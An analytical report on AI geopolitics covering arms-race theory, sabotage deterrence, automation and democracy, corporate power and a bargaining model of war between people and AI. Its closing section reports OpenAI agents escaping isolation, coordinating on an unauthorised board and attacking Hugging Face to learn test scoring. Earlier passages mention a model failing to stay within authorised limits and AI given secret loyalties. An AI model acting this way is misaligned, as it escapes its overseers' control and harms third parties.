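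Critics objected to both the index and the choice of disputes. Because the index multiplies growth rates, two countries whose military spending grows by 20% and 5% get the same score as two whose spending grows by 10% each, although only the second pair is clearly racing. Wallace also counted each pair of warring countries separately, so each world war supplied several cases. Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with different rules and got a very different result. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and ten of the thirteen wars in his data had no such build-up before them.

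Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by comparing the rival measures and samples, and concluded that disputes escalate more often when both sides are arming. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that the interesting question was now what explained the correlation. Arms races might cause wars directly, or indirectly by making governments more hostile. The link might also be spurious, because countries that expect to fight each other buy weapons first. Nobody can run an experiment to separate these explanations, and great powers have fought too few wars for statistics to separate them well.

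Wallace's minimum claim, that an arms race is a useful early warning, withstands most of this criticism. His estimate of how dangerous arms races are does not hold up, because changing the counting rules cuts the share of races that ended in war from 82% to 25%. The Cold War, the largest arms race in history, ended without direct war between the two superpowers. It is only one case, but it is the closest precedent for a race between two nuclear powers today.

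### Is the AI competition an arms race?

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition over AI is not an arms race. In an arms race, rivals rapidly increase their military spending or forces in response to each other. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon was spending about $5 billion a year on AI research, or 0.7% of its budget. Most AI development was commercial, so he thought competition over AI was no more an arms race than competition over computers. He still considered it dangerous, because armed forces afraid of falling behind might deploy systems without enough testing, or fight at a speed that people can't control.

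His spending figure is now old, and two works from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about what has changed. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the technology investor Charles Ferguson (2026) thinks an arms race is clearly under way. He expects uncrewed weapons to replace most crewed ones because they can be smaller, cheaper and expendable. He argues that armies will need AI to direct them, since no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands a day. Being a superpower would then require investment comparable to what the United States and the Soviet Union spent on nuclear weapons. He doubts that either the United States or China will accept limits on AGI, since several other countries and companies are pursuing it.

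Ferguson's best evidence is about drones. Ukraine expects to make ten million this year, while an American plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. Chinese manufacturers may produce 8 to 15 million, though many of those are presumably for civilian buyers. These figures show that countries are competing to produce weapons in which AI matters more and more. They are much weaker evidence of competition to build the most capable models. Ferguson has investments in AI, including shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, so limits on its development could cost him money. However, he complains that export controls on China are too weak, and most Nvidia shareholders do not want stricter ones.

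Rendall and colleagues think it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. The American side does talk as if they are. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But neither government has imposed anything like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear research, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chips. China has not clearly acted, at least in public, as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

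Rendall and colleagues are probably right that China is not racing for now. The weakness of their argument is that a secret programme would also look quiet in public, but a government can't easily hide the chips and electricity that a serious attempt would need, and China's share of the world's compute is small. Rendall and colleagues also warn that if Americans keep insisting there is a race, China may decide it has to join one.

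Wallace defines an arms race as both sides expanding their forces quickly at the same time. Drone production may fit that definition, but the development of AI models does not. Powell's condition for war, however, depends on how fast power shifts and how much would be lost in a war, not on what causes the shift. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's railways and population as well as its army. A commercial race that gave one country a sudden lead would alarm its rival just as much as a military race with the same result.

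### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If sudden shifts in power cause wars, one way to prevent war is to stop any state from causing such a shift. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. A state could begin with covert operations that spoil a rival's training runs. If those failed, it could attack the power supply or the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

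To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and want rivals to be able to see some of what happens inside. In the worked example, successful sabotage would keep the declining state's chance of winning from falling too far in one period, with much smaller losses than a war.

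Governments have considered stopping a rival in this way before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built large arsenals. This suggests that a government may decline to act even when it expects a dangerous shift and can see its source.

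The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing differs. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait until its rival attacks and still retaliate, so it has no reason to hurry. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to sabotage its rival's project before it succeeds, and may be too late if it waits for proof. MAIM therefore gives states a reason to act early on weak evidence, which is the situation Debs and Monteiro found most dangerous. It also lacks a clear threshold for action, because an attempt to build superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, could look like a company training its next product.

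Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, so an attack on one training run might delay it by only weeks. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave fewer obvious targets. Bombing would do more damage, but few governments would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Rendall and colleagues cite a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney on this point, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

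Transparency could help with several of these problems, since a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to attack on suspicion. But Ferguson argues that inspections would give each side a chance to steal from the other's AI systems and learn how to disable them. He also thinks verification is nearly impossible, because software and training data are easy to hide or falsify. This claim is too strong for compute, which inspectors could count, but it is a fair objection to any agreement about how people use that compute.

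The threat of sabotage is believable when the sabotage is covert and limited, and such operations would probably slow a rival down. But the argument Hendrycks and colleagues make requires sabotage to do more than that, because a delay of a few months would matter only if the side that was behind could use the time to catch up.

### The pauses and talks of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies voluntarily slowed down, which would not be expected in an all-out race. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training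 of its most capable models again in September after further incidents. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

These pauses look more like product recalls than arms control. Each company paused because its own systems had misbehaved, and none made its pause conditional on what China did. The pauses were also short or partial, and by December AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the companies had believed that a few weeks' delay could give China permanent dominance, they would have been much more reluctant to pause.

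The calls for a general slowdown fit an arms race more closely, because the people making them don't want to stop alone. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, but coordinating the pace of development is harder. A company that slows down may lose customers to competitors, which is ordinary commercial rivalry, and its government may fear losing ground to China. Trump publicly played down the calls for a slowdown.

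Talks between governments have gone less far. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with another exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made accidents less dangerous but did not limit weapons, and the first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles came nine years later. The AI channel could similarly help clear up misunderstandings, such as when one government mistakes a runaway AI agent for a cyberattack by the other.

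It does much less to solve the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength, and a long pause by the leading American companies could in principle have that effect. But China would have to be able to verify the pause, and in September 2026 it had little evidence beyond the companies' own announcements.

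## Does AI make rulers less dependent on their people?

The commitment problem also arises inside countries, between a ruling group and everyone else. Industrial states needed workers to tax and soldiers to fight. People who could strike, refuse to serve or revolt won concessions from their rulers, including the vote. If AI can do the work and the fighting, people may lose that leverage. Power could then shift within a country even if the balance of power between countries stayed the same.

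### How the threat of revolt won the vote

During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, small elites in western Europe gave the vote to millions of poorer people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites did so to avoid revolution. An elite could hand out money while crowds were in the streets, but it had no reason to continue once they went home, so nobody believed its promises. With the vote, people could set taxes themselves instead of relying on those promises.

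A simplified version of their model shows when an elite has to go that far. Suppose a country produces 100 a year and the poor, who are four-fifths of the population, get 40 of it. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the poor with the other 50. If the poor had the vote, they would tax all income at 50% and share the proceeds equally, which would give them 60. (A higher rate would drive people out of the taxed economy.)

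The elite would prefer to pay the poor 60 only in years when a revolution is possible, and 40 in other years. Let q be the chance that a revolution is possible in any one year, and suppose people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. In a year when the poor could revolt, the elite's offer is worth the same to them as a steady income of

60 − 0.9 × 20 × (1 − q)

If q is 0.2, this comes to 45.6. That is less than the 50 the poor could get from a revolution, so the elite must give them the vote. If q is 0.6, it comes to 52.8, and occasional payments are enough. A frequent threat of revolution therefore makes democracy less likely, because the poor can expect another payment soon. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got democracy.

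Their main evidence is historical. When Earl Grey introduced Britain's first reform bill in 1831, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots broke out in Hyde Park the year before the Second Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The usual rival explanation is that the Conservatives passed the 1867 act to win votes. But the act enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where the party was strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election.

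These cases can't show whether unrest causes reform, because historians can find unrest before almost any reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2011) instead looks at revolutions abroad, which could frighten an elite but had nothing to do with its own country's politics. In 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938, each extra revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe raised the share of potential voters who had the vote by just under 2 percentage points at first, and by about 33 points in the long run. The first figure is more reliable, because the second is in effect the first multiplied by about 17 to allow for how slowly voting rules changed.

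Aidt and Jensen found little support for the idea that rising incomes, schooling and city life brought democracy by themselves. This matters for AI because people often explain the link between technology and democracy in those terms. 80,000 Hours, for example, credits the Industrial Revolution with making democracy possible because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use the new technology. Aidt and Jensen's results suggest that elites gave up power mainly because they feared their people, and less because they needed them to be educated.

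### How conscription raised taxes on the rich

Mass armies gave ordinary people another kind of leverage. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage argue that when governments conscripted the poor, voters demanded that the rich pay more in return. Their later study, *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, compared inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000 in countries that mobilised for mass war and countries that did not, before and after mobilisation. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes, and little evidence that widening the vote did. Juliana Londoño Vélez found a similar pattern for income tax, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). Wars in which more than 2% of the population served made taxes on high incomes rise faster than other taxes, and this effect outlasted the war.

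British Members of Parliament were more likely to vote for taxing the rich if their constituencies had lost a larger share of their conscripts in the First World War. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, found this using the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died. The need to repay war debts, another possible reason for taxing the rich, can't explain the difference between constituencies, because the debt was the same for the whole country. The effect was strongest among Conservatives. Left-wing parties also gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote for each extra percentage point of a constituency's conscripts who died. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

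These findings don't fit well with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the vote is valuable because it lets the poor tax the rich. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, the vote led to heavy inheritance taxes only when the state also needed soldiers. In that case, if AI reduced the need for soldiers, people might keep the vote but gain less from it than they used to.

### Three ways AI could break the link

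If machines can both produce goods and enforce orders, a government can manage without its citizens' cooperation. But a government that automates its factories while still relying on human soldiers and police could be in more danger than before. In the example above, suppose that machines replace workers and the income of the poor falls from 40 to 10. Even a revolution that destroyed 70% of the economy would then make the poor better off, because it would leave them with 30. If machines could also put down any revolt, the elite would no longer need to offer the poor anything.

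The best-known version of the argument compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil money don't depend on taxing their people, so they have less reason to educate them or keep them healthy. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AGI will give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people. It expects firms to stop hiring junior staff first, then lay off workers at higher and higher levels, until people without capital can no longer work their way up. This could happen without anyone wanting to harm the public, because spending on schools would no longer pay for itself.

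*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. As AI takes over the work of employees, officials and artists, all three have less reason to respond to what people want, and changes in one encourage changes in the others. For example, a company that has replaced staff with AI might lobby for laws that help it replace more. No single breakthrough is necessary, and nobody has to seize power. Even rulers could lose control if those who followed AI advice kept beating those who didn't.

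*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that this kind of scenario assumes AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful in a democracy, where people who are losing their jobs can still vote to slow AI down. It is more plausible if each country fears falling behind the others.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the risk that a few people, or even one, could suddenly seize power. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Today even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, whereas robot soldiers might have obeyed him. The Assembly voted within hours to end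 martial law, and Yoon later lost his office.

In a Forethought report, Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that inspectors would struggle to find, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The report recommends that developers check for secret loyalties and share access to their best systems, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. An AI army might protect citizens better than a human army if its builders made it refuse illegal orders, but citizens would have to trust those builders.

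| | Who loses power | Who gains it | What AI has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence curse | Most citizens | Governments and companies that profit from AI | Most paid work |
| Gradual disempowerment | Eventually everyone | Institutions that AI largely runs | Most work, including government and culture |
| AI-enabled coup | Everyone outside a small group | Whoever controls the AI | Plan, hack and design weapons better than the best experts |

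A coup doesn't require mass unemployment, so it could happen long before AI can do every job. The intelligence curse could take hold in a country that still has elections.

### Is AI like oil?

The comparison with oil is the easiest of these arguments to check. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Their governments can use oil revenue to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many of these countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. They compared each country with itself as its oil income changed, going as far back as 1800, and found no general harm to democracy.

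Jørgen Andersen and Ross then re-examined the same data and found that oil did make democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s, when governments in poorer countries took control of profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. This makes the comparison between AI and oil less alarming for most countries, because private companies, mostly American, receive most of the income from AI, and a government that buys AI from them still has to pay with something its own people produce.

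Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saves most of the government's oil income in a public fund. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions were the reason Norway did better. Norway is also a poor guide to full automation, because most Norwegians kept working in other industries and paying taxes. Kuwait and Qatar may be better guides, because foreigners do much of the work there and the governments give citizens high incomes but little political power.

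Oil also differs from AI because it keeps its value in the ground. A company that sells AI has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, and strong competition could leave it with little profit for a government to tax. On the other hand, a government can stop depending on its taxpayers long before the economy stops needing workers. In 1900 nitrates and iodine made up 14% of Chile's GDP but brought in about half of the government's revenue.

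### The rise and fall of the mass army

Supporters of the continuity view can answer that technology has already made soldiers more necessary and then less necessary, without ending democracy. Before railways, a very large army would eat all the food nearby and starve. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. After 1859, when railways first played a large part in a war, wartime armies were on average about 2 million larger. The share of the population in the armed forces rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 1.6% in the eighteenth century.

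After 1970, as missiles became accurate enough to replace many soldiers, this share fell back to roughly its level before the railways. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this fall, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Nuclear weapons probably also contributed. Britain stopped conscripting people in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but everyone who had the vote kept it.

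Taxes on the rich did not last as well. The top American income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. The fall had many causes, but it fits the argument in EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of a later book by Scheve and Stasavage, that the case for such taxes weakened as memories of the world wars faded. People seem to have lost part of what they had won when governments stopped needing mass armies.

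After mass armies ended, governments still needed people as workers, officials, police and taxpayers. In the rich countries of the OECD, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions. Full automation would remove most of these needs at once, so the survival of democracy since 1970 is weak evidence that democracy would survive full automation.

An elite can also take back the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that it can't, but in their own account France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, a year after introducing it for all men. The best reply for the continuity view is that citizens of a democracy will still have the vote while AI spreads, and could use it to tax AI profits or put shares in AI companies into a public fund. People under a dictatorship don't have that option.

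A government that needed fewer soldiers would also be freer to fight abroad. If machines did most of the fighting, a large state could keep fighting a distant war, like the American one in Vietnam, for longer without losing support at home. This would shift power between countries even if their economies and weapons were otherwise equal.

### How far has automation gone?

AI has probably begun to affect some workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. This resembles the first stage of Drago and Laine's process, in which firms stop hiring junior staff. But in October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab reported that the overall mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread. Most American firms don't use AI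 in production, so governments depend on workers almost as much as before.

Rulers also still depend on soldiers and police. Russia has recruited roughly 30,000 men a month for its war in Ukraine, often paying them more than a year's average wage to join. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition to pick out suspects from more than 3 million scanned faces, but officers still had to make the 962 arrests that resulted.

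Surveillance is closer to full automation because it consists mostly of watching, listening and reading. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on a huge number of informers. AI could now do much of that work. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in a 2023 study that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that places with more of the technology then had fewer protests in weather that would normally encourage them. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with suspected links to the Chinese government after their users asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media. Democracies want these abilities too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which led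 to a public dispute.

The full argument requires machines that can run farms, power stations and police forces with almost no human help, and nothing in use today comes close. But a government could weaken the threat of revolt much sooner. Acemoglu and Robinson leave out the difficulty of organising a revolution, which each person will join only if enough others do. Cheap surveillance makes this harder, because the police can find the organisers before a crowd gathers. A government could then still need its people's work but have much less reason to fear them.

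## Can companies or AI systems hold power in their own right?

A government that replaces officials and soldiers with AI depends less on its people but more on whoever supplies the AI, which today is usually a private company. Companies could therefore gain power at the expense of governments. They can't pass the test of agency, though, because they are groups of people and the test is whether AI systems can hold power themselves.

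### What the companies control

The leading developers decide who may use their best models. In June 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, the model AISI had tested on its cyber ranges, only to trusted partners such as banks and large technology firms. It had just added 150 more organisations to that group (Fortune, 2026). A private company was therefore choosing which organisations could use the best available tool to search their own networks for weaknesses.

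Developers also control a great deal of compute, though they rent much of it. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and related infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run until 2045. These contracts give Anthropic access to compute, but they are also a weakness because it has to pay its suppliers even if its sales fall.

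Segal argues that technology companies' power is becoming comparable, in some respects, to that of countries. AI laboratories understand their models better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could surprise a government. They also have more money. The US government invested about $3.3 billion in AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Private investment pays for much besides research, but neither that nor the omitted defence research can explain so large a gap. Segal adds that companies could set technical standards before governments write rules, and could cut off a weaker state during a dispute over tax or content moderation.

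Anthropic's revenue figures are the most reliable, because it had to file them with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public in November. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It reported a net loss of $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of the loss was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

OpenAI has no public shares and discloses less. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on one unnamed person for its figure, and gives about $17 billion for Anthropic in the same quarter. Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, is even less reliable. Reports in September put OpenAI's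 annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave $50 billion.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year. The American federal government collects more than 70 times as much and can tax and arrest people. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, but that valuation is an estimate of future profits, which the company can't spend today.

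Very few people would hold whatever power Anthropic gains. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company's seven founders share 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary matter. A separate trust elects most of the board.

### How governments controlled earlier companies

The East India Company had far more of a state's powers than any AI company has. It began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal charter. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of well over 150,000 men.

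Parliament gained control of the Company in stages. In 1773, when the Company was short of money, the government lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise its rule in Bengal. A law of 1784 let ministers direct its political and military decisions, and another in 1813 ended most of its trade monopoly. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army.

The East India Company's soldiers were in India, while its directors, shareholders and legal charter were in London. It could overthrow the ruler of Bengal, but it couldn't defy Parliament. AI companies are in a similar position. An American developer might be able to pressure a small country that relies on its models, but its staff and much of its equipment are within reach of American police.

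Standard Oil had no army, but it dominated a market, refining roughly 90% of American oil by about 1880. Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the Standard Oil trust in 1892, but the owners reorganised the business under New Jersey's more permissive laws. By the time the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, competition and new oil fields had already cut its share of refining to about two-thirds.

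Both governments eventually prevailed over the companies, but it took Parliament 85 years from its first major intervention and Washington 21 years from its first antitrust law. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, and if AI companies keep growing at anything like its rate since then, governments won't have decades to respond. The British state also took over the Company's army and empire. A government that took over an AI company would likewise gain its power, which could make an AI-enabled coup easier.

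### What governments can do now

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in outside auditors and have their boards oversee the work. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and set minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether the companies keep their promises, but the accord has no legal penalties if they don't. The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according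 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

State laws are binding, but their penalties are small. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reports. Standard Oil escaped Ohio's court by moving its legal home. It would be harder for an AI company to escape state laws this way because it would still want customers in California and New York.

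Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of each side's strength. The company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed forcing it to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

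In August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. A month later, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation under a different law. Anthropic has challenged that decision.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere. If only one company had a good enough model, its refusal would matter much more. The Pentagon also failed to change Anthropic's mind. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, which is less than 1% of what the company took in over nine months. The order that military contractors cut their ties with Anthropic was a bigger threat. Anthropic's main defence was to sue, so it relied on the government to obey its own courts, whereas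 the East India Company could rely on its army in Bengal.

### Countries that depend on a few suppliers

Most governments can't build, inspect or adapt the most advanced AI systems, and depend on a few foreign companies for chips, cloud services and models. An essay in E-International Relations treats this as what the political economist Susan Strange called structural power, the ability to shape the systems that others have to operate in. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and others are building AI into their public services, which could make them more dependent on foreign suppliers unless they develop their own. The European Union writes influential rules for AI but gets many of its models and cloud services from elsewhere.

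Countries have exploited such dependence before. Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables at the start of the First World War, and later read German messages that had to travel over other countries' cables. In 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which had bought about 80% of its oil there, and Japan went to war instead of giving up its conquests in China. The payment-messaging network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and SWIFT reconnected many of the banks in 2016. SWIFT disconnected several Russian banks in 2022, but Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. These cases suggest that cutting a country off can do serious damage but only sometimes wins concessions.

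| What the customer depends on | Can the supplier cut it off quickly? | Can the supplier see how the customer uses it? | Can it give the customer biased advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cables | Yes | Often | No |
| Oil | Yes, but stocks last for months | No | No |
| International payments | Yes | Often | No |
| AI chips | New deliveries only | Usually not | No |
| AI model run by its supplier | Yes | Often | Yes |
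| Downloaded AI model | No | No | Yes, through its training |

The main difference, shown in the last column, is that AI models can affect which facts an analyst sees and which options reach a minister. DeepSeek's models, for example, follow the Chinese government's line on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Users soon notice bias on a famous subject, but they might miss a slight bias towards the supplier's country in trade advice.

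Even the Pentagon worries about depending on a supplier. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges in the two cases disagreed about how much control Anthropic keeps over a model after delivery. The August ruling found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models in national security systems. The appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A small country would find it even harder to judge what its supplier could do.

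Open-weight models limit a company's power to cut countries off from AI, because a country that loses access to the best model can still run an open one that is some months older, if it has the chips. The suppliers' governments also have some of this power, since the US government can stop American sales through export controls. For now, other countries' dependence on AI probably strengthens the United States and China more than it strengthens any company.

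### Could people and AI systems go to war?

An AI system that pursued an aim against its operators' wishes would be a political actor, unlike any earlier machine. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers whether people and such systems would fight or reach a deal.

He uses the bargaining model that Fearon applied to states. Suppose the two sides are disputing resources worth 1, AI has a chance p of winning a war, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. From a war, each side can expect

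AI: p × (1 − d)

people: (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is then at least as good for both sides as fighting.

A deal may be impossible if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose people think they have a 70% chance of winning, while the AI systems put their own chance at 60%. People then expect 0.56 from a war and the AI systems expect 0.48. These add up to 1.04, more than the total of 1 they have to divide. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because a test score doesn't translate into a chance of victory and there has been no earlier war to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI could never resist them.

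The commitment problem makes a deal between people and AI systems even harder to reach, because the systems would keep improving and could later demand better terms. People might ask for an off-switch, but a system that accepted one would give up much of its power to bargain over anything else.

Such a war might also be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can hold back if each expects the other to respect an obvious line, such as a river or a ban on poison gas. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. People spare each other's cities partly to protect their own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may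 be inside human cities.

The model assumes that AI systems have goals that conflict with people's. Goldstein argues that this is likely because power and resources help with almost any goal. But a system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday has little use for more power or resources. The argument is stronger for systems with lasting, open-ended goals, and companies are trying to build AI that can carry out long plans.

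Goldstein also assumes that AI systems can reason strategically. Even if they can, they might not act as a single side, because they would work for rival companies and governments and could end up fighting each other. Goldstein replies that they could learn to cooperate through strikes and shared funds, and that rebels can fight a civil war without a government.

His third assumption is that AI has roughly as much power as people. Skill alone isn't enough for this, because AI systems need power stations and chip factories that people run. A war could destroy much of what both sides want, which makes d large. Once d reaches 0.5, disagreement about who would win can no longer rule out a deal, even if each side is certain of victory, but the commitment problem would remain. Goldstein accepts that his model would no longer apply if AI became so much stronger than people that it had no more reason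 to bargain with them than people have to bargain with ants. Rapid improvement in AI makes war likely in his model, but it would also shorten the period in which the model applies.

His proposals include better tests of what AI can do, limits on how fast it improves, and a state for AI systems in a place such as Antarctica. He also suggests giving AI systems property rights, so that they gain from trade and have more to lose in a war. But property rights would also give them money, which they would need to become a rival power.

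### The unauthorised attacks of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another. METR, which investigated, reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored.

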